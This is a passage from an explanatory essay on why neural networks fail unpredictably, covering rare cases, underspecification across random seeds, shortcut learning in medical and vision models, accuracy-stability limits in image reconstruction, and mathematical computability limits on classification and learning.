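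The example assumes that the network must trade one group off against the other. A large enough network may be able to fit both, and then training for average accuracy doesn't prevent it from doing so. Even so, a handful of training examples may be too few to reveal the general pattern, and training may stop before their small influence has had much effect.

Language models show this dependence on frequency when they recall facts. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that larger models have raised average performance while failures persist on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge. *RPDR* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a model confuses a rare fact with a more popular one. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), larger models still show significant gaps between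 common and rare knowledge. These last two papers cite studies from 2022 to 2024 for this pattern, so the evidence is better for its existence than for its size in the best models of 2026.

One remedy is to retrieve relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question, as *RPDR* does, so the model can read the rare fact instead of recalling it. This helps with facts that somebody has written down, but not with recognising a rare disease in an image.

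Engineers could also change the objective so that training minimises the average loss of whichever group does worst, instead of the average loss over all examples. Version 2 would then score much better, with a worst-group loss of 0.101 against 5.0. So the neglect of rare cases is not inherent in networks or in learning from examples. But this objective protects only groups that somebody has defined in advance and collected examples of, and the failures that surprise users tend to occur outside those groups.

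### Equal scores, different behaviour

In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks copied some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, giving 1110 (14) for 1111 (15), for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so "copy every digit" and "copy the other digits and end with 0" fit the training data equally well. The two rules would also score the same on any test that used only even numbers.

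*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many different networks that score about equally well on fresh data of the same kind. This is a problem when those networks behave differently in use. Marcus's networks all learned the wrong rule, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the rule a network learns can depend on chance.

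They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then tested the copies on heavily distorted ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

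| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs. Their scores on pixelated ones varied more than twenty times as much, which puts most of them somewhere between 15% and 25%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on distorted ones. If the training data had forced the networks to learn a particular bad rule, all the copies should have had the same weakness.

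Broad pretraining helped BiT a great deal on average, nearly tripling accuracy on pixelated images, but copies of the model still differed. They varied about twenty times as much on images with changed contrast as on ordinary ones. All 30 copies began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final stage of training, so they would probably vary more if developers repeated the whole process.

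The group found the same problem in a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the system varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital using the new camera could not have told from the standard test which copy would work best on its images.

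After training, a network's weights are fixed, so it repeats the same mistakes. Randomness in training affects which mistakes those are, so a retrained model may fail on inputs that the old one handled well, even if its test score stays the same.

Recent studies have found such differences in language models too, but have not repeated the full experiment on the largest ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities predicted by five training runs of each of several small models, with 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs' predictions became more similar while the models learned how common each word is, then diverged as the models began to use context, even though every run kept improving. Later in training, the larger of these models slowly converged again, but the smallest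 never did.

On rare words, the runs differed more after training than before. Untrained networks all give every word roughly the same probability, which makes this increase less dramatic. But it fits the averaging problem, since words that contribute little to the loss also do little to constrain the network. The effect of size is encouraging for today's far larger models, if it continues.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek, with only the random seed changed between runs. Two runs had almost the same average score, 76.2 and 76.4, but one left out the requested answer line 10% of the time and the other 3%. The remaining run scored only 68.7 and left the line out 41% of the time, so average accuracy also varied with the seed. Three runs are too few to show how common such differences are.

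*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, each with its own starting weights and data order. The runs averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tasks. These scores show no large swings in the average, but they aren't evidence against underspecification, which predicts stable averages along with differences that appear under changed conditions.

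D'Amour and colleagues' own data provide the best reply to the underspecification argument. They trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between their choices and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Developers could therefore have chosen a version that relied less on stereotypes with almost no loss of accuracy. When many networks score equally well, some may also behave well in other respects, and an extra test or a term in the objective can select them.

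*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) presents methods for making equally accurate models agree. One method finds pairs of models that disagree around a given case and corrects their predictions there. This reduced disagreement on several datasets while accuracy stayed competitive. But models can agree and still be wrong. If the data contain only even numbers, for example, they can't show which of two models is right about 15.

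### Cues that work only in training

Underspecification leaves the choice of rule to chance, but networks also consistently tend to pick up easy cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. During training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions.

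Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can do well by detecting grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that simply collecting more data doesn't remove such shortcuts, because a larger collection of ordinary photographs still shows most cows on grass.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives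 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital only | 0.861 |

The last row describes a trivial rule that ignores the patient's lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It did better on the combined test than the network did at any single hospital. Networks could also correctly identify the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Geirhos and colleagues mention one clue, a metal token on the scan that differs between hospitals.

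The network did about as well at the unfamiliar hospital in Indiana as at Mount Sinai alone, so this study's often-cited fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not mean it was exceptionally bad in the new place. The higher figure came from the combined test, where telling the hospitals apart raised the network's score. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

A controlled experiment confirmed the mechanism. The group built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Networks trained with pneumonia rates of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other performed better on new images from those hospitals than networks trained with 5% at both, but the gain did not carry over to images from Indiana. In the main study, the group also trained networks on images from Mount Sinai alone and from the NIH alone. Including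 these networks, performance was significantly lower at unfamiliar hospitals than at familiar ones in three of five comparisons.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a larger drop, with models losing half their predictive performance at new hospitals. The researchers had expected data from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues, but models trained on such data also did badly elsewhere.

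Shortcuts persist in recent models that learn from huge collections of images and captions. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that classify an image by finding the closest text description. In one test, the models classify cars as city types, such as sports cars, or country types, such as pickups. Each type appears against urban and rural backgrounds and next to objects such as traffic lights or cows. The score is the accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations.

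Two models that both got about 83% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this test. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so on that combination the misleading cues often influenced the second model's answer more than the car did. Across all the models, the number of weights had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary accuracy but only 0.05 with the worst-group score. Among pairs of models that differed only in size, the larger one did better in 12 cases and worse in 13.

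The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different models, so some of the gap may have other causes. Still, the model that scored 86.4% had no special training against these cues. This is the strongest evidence that broad pretraining on good data can reduce the shortcut problem, although none of the 194 models had more than 3.6 billion weights.

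Newer systems that combine images with a language model also take shortcuts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models including Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 and finds that they often rely on the background instead of the object. It proposes sorting examples by whether the object or the background supports the answer, then using the sorted examples to remove the false association. In related work, *RoentMod* edits chest X-rays to find and correct the shortcuts a model uses.

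A network's design can also rule out a known shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons. All of these repairs require someone to suspect the cue first. At Mount Sinai and the NIH, average accuracy didn't reveal the problem, because it improved when the model used the hospital as a cue.

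### Accuracy against stability

For some problems, the data contain too little information for a system to be both accurate and stable. Medical image reconstruction is the best-studied case. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner may take 16,384 measurements to produce a picture of 65,536 pixels. In the standard mathematical model, the measurements are y = Ax, where x is the picture and A is a known matrix. The picture can then change in 49,152 independent ways without changing the measurements.

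Image reconstruction software must fill in missing information. Sparse regularisation, an established method, assumes that images have a simple structure in a suitable mathematical description, while a neural network learns from examples what images look like. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) reports that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for this task. In one experiment, a network called AUTOMAP reproduced an image well, but changes to the image too small to see caused severe errors in its output. Sparse regularisation was about as accurate and much more stable.

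Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain why. Take two pictures x and x' whose measurements y and y' differ by at most δ, and suppose that a method Ψ recovers both to within an error of ε. To get from x to x', we can go from x to its reconstruction, from there to the other reconstruction, and from there to x'. The direct distance can't be longer than this detour, so

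‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε + ‖Ψ(y) − Ψ(y')‖ + ε.

The two reconstructions are therefore at least ‖x − x'‖ − 2ε apart, although their measurements differ by no more than δ. Dividing the change in output by the change in input gives the method's sensitivity:

sensitivity ≥ (‖x − x'‖ − 2ε) / δ.

Suppose two pictures are a distance of 1 apart, their measurements differ by 0.01, and the method recovers each picture to within 0.1. The recovered pictures are then at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 apart, so the sensitivity is at least 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. This means that somewhere between the two sets of measurements, the method magnifies a small error at least 80 times.

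Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on a brain image with and without a small tumour. The tumour had a size of 0.4 in their units but changed the measurements by only 0.0056. The network learned to reconstruct both images well, but a small disturbance to the healthy brain's measurements made a tumour appear in the reconstruction, and another made the real tumour vanish. Sparse regularisation avoided this problem only because it never showed the tumour.

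The bound holds for any method of reconstruction, not only neural networks. Training contributes to the problem because it rewards accuracy on each example without penalising instability. If the training set contains two pictures like these, lowering the loss on both pushes the network towards instability. Gottschling and colleagues also show that requiring the output to agree with the measurements does not help, because both pictures can fit the measurements almost equally well.

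Random noise can produce the harmful disturbances without an attacker. The paper proves that they fill whole regions around the bad inputs, so under reasonable assumptions noise has a nonzero probability of producing one. That probability could be tiny, but the group tried only a few random disturbances on another network before finding one that put a visible false dark area in its output.

Penalising sensitivity during training would make the network more stable, but by the same inequality it would also raise the minimum error. If engineers cap the sensitivity at 10 in the numerical example, the error on at least one of the two pictures must be at least (1 − 10 × 0.01) / 2 = 0.45, instead of 0.1. The cap may still be the right choice where a false tumour would do more harm than a blurred image.

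The bound does not depend on a network's size or training data, so it applies to large pretrained models too. Research on the problem continues, and *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) covers fundamental limits and provable ways of assessing invented details. Broad pretraining can help when only one of the two pictures is realistic, because the network can then ignore the other. It cannot help when the pictures show a brain with and without a tumour, because both occur in real patients. The solution in that case is to measure something that distinguishes them. If extra measurements raised the difference δ from 0.01 to 0.5, the minimum sensitivity in the example would fall from 80 to 1.6.

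## Are there mathematical limits on what a digital computer can guarantee?

There are mathematical limits, but they apply to guarantees that cover every possible input, and little can be inferred from them about how often a system fails in use. Several groups of mathematicians have proved that, for some problems posed in exact real numbers, no program on a digital computer is correct for every input, however much time and memory it has. Better training could not remove such a limit, because the limit applies to any method that runs on a digital computer.

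### Computing with real numbers

The standard mathematical model of a digital computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes symbols, and a fixed list of rules that control the head. It never runs out of time or tape and never has a hardware error, so if no Turing machine can do a task, no real digital computer can either.

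A Turing machine handles whole numbers and fractions exactly, but it can never finish writing the infinitely many digits of π. Turing instead represented such a number by a program. A real number x is computable if some program, given any k, produces a fraction within 2^(−k) of x. π is computable in this sense, but most real numbers are not, because there are far fewer programs than real numbers (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*).

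A function f is computable if an algorithm can turn ever better approximations of x into ever better approximations of f(x). The user states an acceptable error. The algorithm works out how precisely it needs the input, reads it to that precision, and stops with an answer that is certain to lie within the stated error. To square a number x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.001, for example, it can read x to within 0.0005. If q is the approximation, also between 0 and 1, then

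|x² − q²| = |x − q| × (x + q) ≤ 0.0005 × 2 = 0.001.

This definition rules out functions that jump. By the time an algorithm stops, it has read its input to only finite precision, so it gives the same answer for every number that fits what it has read. If the function jumps somewhere among those numbers, that answer cannot be close to the correct value on both sides of the jump. A computable function must therefore be continuous, which means that small enough changes in the input make only small changes in the output.

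Boche and colleagues note, however, that a Turing machine can only receive computable numbers, so only jumps between computable numbers matter. For example, a function that equals 1 for every computable number and 0 for all others jumps everywhere, yet a program that always prints 1 computes it.

For the same reason, no algorithm can decide in every case whether two real numbers are equal. If they differ, comparing enough digits will show it. If they are equal, the algorithm can never stop checking, because the digits compared so far can't rule out a difference in a later one.

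### Classes that touch

A classifier assigns each input to one of a few classes, so its output has to jump at the boundaries between classes. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) work out when an algorithm can still classify every input correctly, which depends on how the classes lie next to each other. Allowing small errors in the class number does not help, because classes are numbered with whole numbers and any answer within less than 0.5 of the right one identifies it.

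| Class 1 | Class 2 | Can an algorithm classify every input correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < x < 1 | 2 < x < 3 | Yes, by reading x to within 0.25 |
| 0 < x < 1 | 1 < x < 2 | Yes, but with no limit on the digits it may need |
| 0 < x < 1 | 1 ≤ x < 2 | No |

In the group's example, the intervals are (0,1) and (2,3), so the algorithm only has to check whether x is below or above 1.5. If the gap between the intervals shrinks to the point 1, and 1 is never an input, the algorithm can keep reading digits of x until they determine whether x is below or above 1.

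This no longer works if 1 is a possible input. Suppose an algorithm reads the input 1 to within 2^(−k) and correctly outputs "class 2". The number 1 − 2^(−k−1) fits the same readings, so the algorithm would also put it in class 2, although it belongs to class 1.

Boche and colleagues call this a Type 1 failure, meaning that no algorithm on a digital computer solves the problem correctly for every input. They state the result for any two classes at distance zero from each other, which is slightly too broad. The numbers below 1 and the numbers above 1 are at distance zero, but an algorithm can separate them if 1 itself is never an input.

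The result also affects systems that should recognise unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs may lie anywhere between 0 and 3, and the system must answer "neither" for those outside (0,1) and (2,3). The "neither" class fills the gap between the two original classes and touches both, so a problem that was easy becomes unsolvable.

The unavoidable errors can be extremely rare, though. An algorithm that reads x to within 10^(−40) can be wrong only when x is that close to the boundary. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the probability of such an input is about 10^(−40). No sensor is that precise, so measurement error would cause wrong answers long before the limits of computability did.

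Boche and colleagues show that a Turing machine can compute a trained neural network's scores to any precision, provided that the network's activation function, the fixed non-linear function in each unit, is computable, so this problem does not affect the scores. The jump occurs in the last step, when software turns the scores into a class.

### Image reconstruction

Type 1 failures also occur in medical image reconstruction. One established method, basis pursuit, is a form of the sparse regularisation described in the previous section. Among all pictures that fit the measurements within a tolerance ε, it looks for one whose pixel values have the smallest total size.

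Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a scanner measures (1 + t)x₁ + x₂, where t describes how much more or less sensitive the scanner is to the first pixel than to the second. Let the measurement be 1 and ε be 0.1. If t is even slightly positive, putting all the brightness in the first pixel requires the least total brightness, and the solution is close to (0.9, 0). If t is slightly negative, the solution is (0, 0.9). An algorithm given t = 0 has to stop after reading t to some finite precision, so it would return the same answer for some slightly positive and some slightly negative values of t, and that answer cannot be close to both solutions.

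The general result covers pictures of any size, as long as there are fewer measurements than pixels and ε is below 1/4. No algorithm that a Turing machine can run will take the scanner's properties and the measurements and always compute a solution to whatever accuracy the user demands. Training cannot produce a network that does this for every scanner, because the network would be such an algorithm. Boche and colleagues sketch a proof that starts from a yes-or-no question about whole numbers that no algorithm can answer in every case. The proof encodes each number as a reconstruction problem whose solution would answer the question for that number. They add that the limit also holds for well-conditioned problems, in which small errors in the data normally do little harm.

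The limit depends on treating the exact minimum as the truth. In the two-pixel example, both pictures fit the measurement and have almost the same total, so a method that accepts a nearly minimal total could return either. But the pictures are completely different, and a doctor would want to know which is right. The deeper difficulty, which no computer can remove, is that the measurement provides little basis for choosing between them.

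### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Even if a correct solver exists, there may be no algorithm that finds it from data in every case. Boche and colleagues call this a Type 2 failure. In their setup, a learning algorithm receives n exact examples of a hidden network's inputs and outputs, along with the number of layers and units, and must reconstruct the network. They prove that every learning algorithm fails for some hidden network, whichever n examples it receives.

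The proof uses networks that behave almost identically but need very different weights. Three units can produce a function that is 0 except for a narrow triangular spike. Suppose the spike is 0.001 high and its sides have a slope of 1,000,000. Examples from this network differ by at most 0.001 from those of a network that always outputs 0. Because a computable learning algorithm is continuous, it will return nearly the same weights for both sets of examples if the spike is low enough. But steep slopes require large weights, so making the spike lower and steeper moves the weights it needs arbitrarily far from the ones the algorithm returns.

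This failure of exact recovery may do no practical harm, because a learner that missed the spike entirely would be wrong by at most 0.001. The group points out that networks with very different weights can represent almost the same function.

The limit no longer applies if the learned network only has to match the training examples to within a fixed tolerance. An algorithm can try all networks with fractional weights one at a time, compute their outputs on the training inputs and stop at the first that fits. It will eventually find one, because fractions can come arbitrarily close to the weights of any network that fits. The search is far too long to be usable, since even ten weights with a thousand candidate values each give 10^30 networks. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, which a lookup table could match just as well.

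Boche and colleagues extend the guarantee to a small region around each example by limiting the size of the weights. If the examples form a fine enough grid, these regions cover every input. But a grid with only ten points along each of 100 input dimensions has 10^100 points. The guarantee also assumes that some network of the chosen size produced the data. The group cites a proof that if none did, and the task is to get close to the lowest possible loss, Type 2 failure returns even for simple networks.

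In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that for some training sets, a network with the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance of computing its outputs on the training examples, even approximately. This holds even if the algorithm makes random choices and can read the examples to any finite precision.

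Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) found in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that suitable networks for image reconstruction exist, but algorithms can compute them only up to a certain precision. Answers within that limit can still be useful. Boche and colleagues similarly concede that, under their own theorem, a network with one fixed accuracy may well be computable, but each accuracy may require a new algorithm that a person has to devise.

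The same group also criticises the model of computation in these earlier proofs. In that model, the algorithm can query an "oracle" that supplies approximations of any real number, including numbers no program can compute. A problem might be unsolvable only because of those extra inputs. Proofs for ordinary Turing machines avoid this objection.

### Stable networks and fixed sizes

The main theorem of Bastounis and colleagues concerns adversarial examples. Suppose points along a line have alternating labels 0, 1, 0, 1, and every second point is shifted sideways by a tiny amount. A small network can label all of them correctly just by detecting the shift. Moving the points sideways by that same amount then makes the network wrong about many of them. This is a shortcut like those in the previous section, except that the misleading cue is too small to see.

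A network that ignores the shift has to follow every alternation along the line, which takes more units as the number of points grows. The group proves that a network of fixed size eventually has too few. For certain classification problems with enough examples, some network of the given size labels every training and test example correctly. But every network of that size mislabels some of them after an imperceptible change to at most two of the input numbers, and the same change causes all of these errors. A network whose size depends on the data can be both accurate and stable on the same problem.

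Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed network size can remove the instability. This includes adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to training. More data can make the instability worse if the network does not grow with it.

However, the theorem applies only to very large datasets. The number of examples must exceed a constant times the 3/2 power of the product of the layer widths (each increased by 1). For a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, that is about 3 × 10^13 examples times the constant. The theorem does not give the constant, but unless it is very small, developers rarely have that many examples for a network this small. The problems are also artificial, with labels that alternate infinitely often as one input approaches zero. The theorem shows that high accuracy can coexist with hidden instability, but it is weak evidence about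 why today's networks are unstable.

### Error flags

If a computer cannot always be right, it would help to know when it is wrong. Numerical software often returns an "exit flag" to signal that a result may be incorrect. Boche and colleagues examine whether an algorithm can provide such flags for problems with a Type 1 failure.

Their example is the sign function, which is −1 for negative numbers and 1 for zero and positive numbers. It jumps at 0, so no algorithm computes it. The smooth function (2/π) × arctan(x) is computable, and it differs from the sign function by less than 0.1 exactly when x is more than about 6.31 away from 0. Using arctan(1000x) instead reduces this distance to about 0.0063, but no computable approximation can stay within 0.1 of the sign function everywhere, because it would have to jump at 0 as well.

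A complete flag would output "good" whenever the approximation is within 0.1 of the truth and "bad" otherwise. These two classes touch at 6.31, so computing the flag raises the same problem it was meant to solve. More generally, on an unbroken range of inputs, a complete flag is possible only if the approximation is good everywhere or bad everywhere, in which case the flag is unnecessary.

A one-sided flag is possible here. An algorithm can read x more and more precisely and report "good" once the reading is precise enough to show that x is beyond 6.31. It reports "good" for every good input and never for a bad one, but it runs forever on an input such as 0.

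We can also put a time limit on it. Suppose the algorithm reads x once, to within 0.01, and reports "good" if the reading is more than 6.33 away from 0 and "don't know" otherwise. This flag always stops and never reports "good" for a bad input. However, it reports "don't know" for a few good inputs just beyond 6.31, and two readings of the same borderline input can lead to different reports. The theorem allows cautious flags of this kind.

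The group's interpretation became more modest between the preprint and the journal version. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel had asked whether machines can recognise tasks they cannot solve and ask a person for help. In the preprint of *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) wrote that digital hardware cannot realise the algorithms Kahneman and Abbeel envisioned. In the journal version, they claim only that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will request help when computability limits its performance. They add that the practical effect of these limits is unclear. The later wording fits the mathematics better, since a car does not need perfect detection to request help in most dangerous situations.

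### Saying "I don't know"

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues apply similar mathematics to questions in ordinary language. They define consistent reasoning as giving correct answers to all sentences that describe the same problem. This is close to robustness against rewording, but it also requires the answers to be right.

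One of their questions is how long to give a patient each of two treatments, with dose rates a₁ and a₂ per second, to reach a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should get only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the time is equally good. The solution therefore jumps from one treatment to the other as the rates pass through equality, just as it jumped between pixels in the reconstruction example.

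Suppose first that each problem comes with a single agreed sentence. The group proves that in this case an AI exists that never answers incorrectly. Only one problem in the collection has equal rates, so the AI can memorise an answer to that problem's sentence. For any other sentence, it computes digits of the two rates until it finds which is larger.

But people can describe a number in endless ways. 1 and 0.999… denote the same number, and so do many programs that print its digits. The group proves that an AI that accepts every description and always answers must be wrong infinitely often. We can construct such a failure by describing a₁ with a program that prints the digits of 1/2 while running a copy of the AI on this same question. If the copy recommends the first treatment, the program makes the later digits slightly smaller, so the second treatment is better. If it recommends the second,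 the program makes them slightly larger.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, anyone with access to the AI's program can write a trillion questions on which the AI fails, each at most 3,312 characters longer than that program (the figure for the programming language MATLAB). Shorter ones also exist. The group describes these as basic arithmetic questions, but they are hard because the description of a number has a program hidden in it, which makes them more like an attack than like anything a customer would ask.

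Detecting the errors is harder than solving the original problems. Even a checker that knows one correct solution cannot always tell whether a different answer is wrong, because when the rates are equal there are infinitely many correct solutions. No checker that uses randomness can beat a coin toss on every input. The group infers from this that a human-level AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. That conclusion is too strong if it refers to ordinary use. The theorem rules out 95% certainty on every question, including those built to defeat the system, but it does not rule out being right about 95% of the questions people actually ask.

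The group's remedy is to let the AI decline to answer. They prove that there is an AI that takes any description of these problems and a time limit, and within that limit either gives a correct answer with a proof or replies "I don't know". With a long enough limit, it solves every problem that has a single solution, but it always declines the one with equal rates. Like the cautious flag, the AI computes digits until they settle the answer or time runs out.

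Such an AI is trustworthy in a very strong sense because it never answers incorrectly, but it needs a proof for every answer. No proof can establish whether a shadow on a patient's X-ray is pneumonia, so a system that reads X-rays has to decide when to abstain using estimates from data.

### Rounding to a finite grid

Digital computers use quantisation, which replaces exact real numbers with values from a fixed grid. A digital photograph, for example, stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255.

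Boche and colleagues show that the limits largely disappear on such a grid. If there are finitely many possible inputs, an algorithm can store the right answer to each one, so any classifier is computable. A learning algorithm can also find a network with whole-number weights that matches the training examples exactly, if such a network produced them. Type 1 failures can still occur on an infinite grid, because some questions about whole numbers are undecidable, but they are much less common there.

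Quantisation removes a theoretical obstacle, but something computable can still be impractical. Even a small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 256^784 possible versions, or about 10^1888, and nobody could make a list that long or know the right answers to put in it.

It also shifts part of the problem to the rounding step. If the original problem is about real numbers and has no computable solution, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the rounded version gives nearly the same answer. A test that could do so would itself be an error flag. An engineer can therefore prove that a program solves the rounded problem but be unable to prove that the rounded problem represents the original one for every input.

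The difficulty does not arise when the problem is already discrete, as in chess, where a piece cannot occupy a position between two squares. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok observed in 2022 that deep learning's most significant progress seemed to be on discrete problems such as chess and Go. That fits their theory, but board games also have clear rules and allow unlimited practice, so it is hard to attribute the progress to computability.

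Real neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and a movable binary point (the base-2 equivalent of a decimal point), and the computer rounds the result of every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any target function, even one with jumps, there is a floating-point network that reproduces the rounded target exactly for all inputs between −1 and 1.

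The network's robustness is also easy to prove. A technique called interval analysis computes bounds on the output for a whole range of inputs at once, and for these networks the bounds are exact. If an ideal classifier on floating-point numbers is robust, some provably robust network makes the same predictions.

Provably robust networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Hwang and colleagues report over 99% accuracy for the best ordinary networks but less than 63% for the best provably robust ones. Their theorem shows that this gap does not come from a limit on what floating-point networks can represent. The gap may well come from training, since the theorem does not show how to train an accurate, provably robust network from examples.

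### Analog hardware

Another proposal is to replace the digital computer. In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale described an idealised machine that stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies and compares them in single steps. This BSS machine can compute the sign function with one comparison. Boche and colleagues use it as a rough model of analog computing, in which physical quantities such as voltages represent numbers directly.

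An algorithm on a BSS machine can solve basis pursuit for real-valued images, which no Turing machine can do. It treats the task as minimising a polynomial over a region defined by polynomial inequalities, which mathematicians already know how to do. But the computation could be far too slow to be useful.

The idealised BSS machine is weaker than a Turing machine in some ways. It cannot compute square roots, logarithms or trigonometric functions exactly, while a Turing machine can compute them to any precision. It therefore fails on one common formulation of image reconstruction that contains a square root, but succeeds once researchers square the term containing it. For complex numbers, which MRI uses, they also have to change or approximate the problem.

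Physical devices are unlikely to match the extra power of a BSS machine, because in these examples all of that power comes from exact real numbers, and physical processes are noisy. To solve the two-pixel problem in every case, an analog device would have to distinguish a sensitivity of exactly 0 from one of 10^(−30). Boche and colleagues acknowledge that noise may prevent exact computation and that it is unclear whether anyone can build a real BSS machine. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem about networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute holds even for BSS machines if the input is only approximate.

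Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the structure of the brain and often mixes analog and digital parts, could save a lot of energy. Boche and colleagues left open how it would affect trustworthiness, and the question still seems unsettled. In *The Shared Prosperity Internet*, which Boche co-wrote, Cabrera, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) only postulate that analog designs could be more trustworthy than digital ones by certain measures, and they list noise as a remaining challenge. Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) report in their survey *Reliable AI* that some of the limits on digital computers persist in the standard models of quantum computing.

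### Do these limits explain real failures?

Many of the failures described so far involve problems that any computer can solve, so a machine that computed perfectly with real numbers would not have prevented them. A pocket calculator can work out two sevenths of 84, which a language model gave as 12. An airline agent that approves a refund three times and refuses it twice is applying a finite policy to a finite request. The pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals because doing so improved its predictions on the training data.

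The Type 1 theorems also apply to every algorithm. They cover basis pursuit, which people designed by hand, and an expert system that must decide whether a measured value exceeds a threshold has the same problem with touching classes as a neural network. So these theorems cannot explain why deep learning is less trustworthy than other software. The Type 2 theorems, which are specific to learning from data, show that no algorithm can recover every network exactly, or come close to the lowest loss on every possible set of training data. But developers only need a network that works well on the task at hand, so they need neither guarantee.

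Boche and colleagues concede much of this. They wrote in 2022 that their barrier "may not be connected to today's instabilities", and stressed that it results from combining a particular mathematical problem with digital hardware. They accept that some decisions, such as those made under incomplete information, have no clear right answer, so their framework does not cover those decisions. They also doubt that people would meet the standard, because of cognitive biases.

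The theorems affect what regulators can demand. Boche and colleagues conclude that developers cannot meet legal requirements for trustworthy AI if courts read them in a strict technical sense, and that less strict measures such as statistical testing must suffice. This is correct for requirements that cover every real-valued input with no tolerance. But a law can also allow a tolerance, cover only a finite set of inputs, or let the system abstain. For example, the theorems don't rule out a braking system that always estimates distances to within a centimetre, because it never has to distinguish distances that differ by less than its sensors can measure.

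## Do larger models, more data or training on failures solve it?

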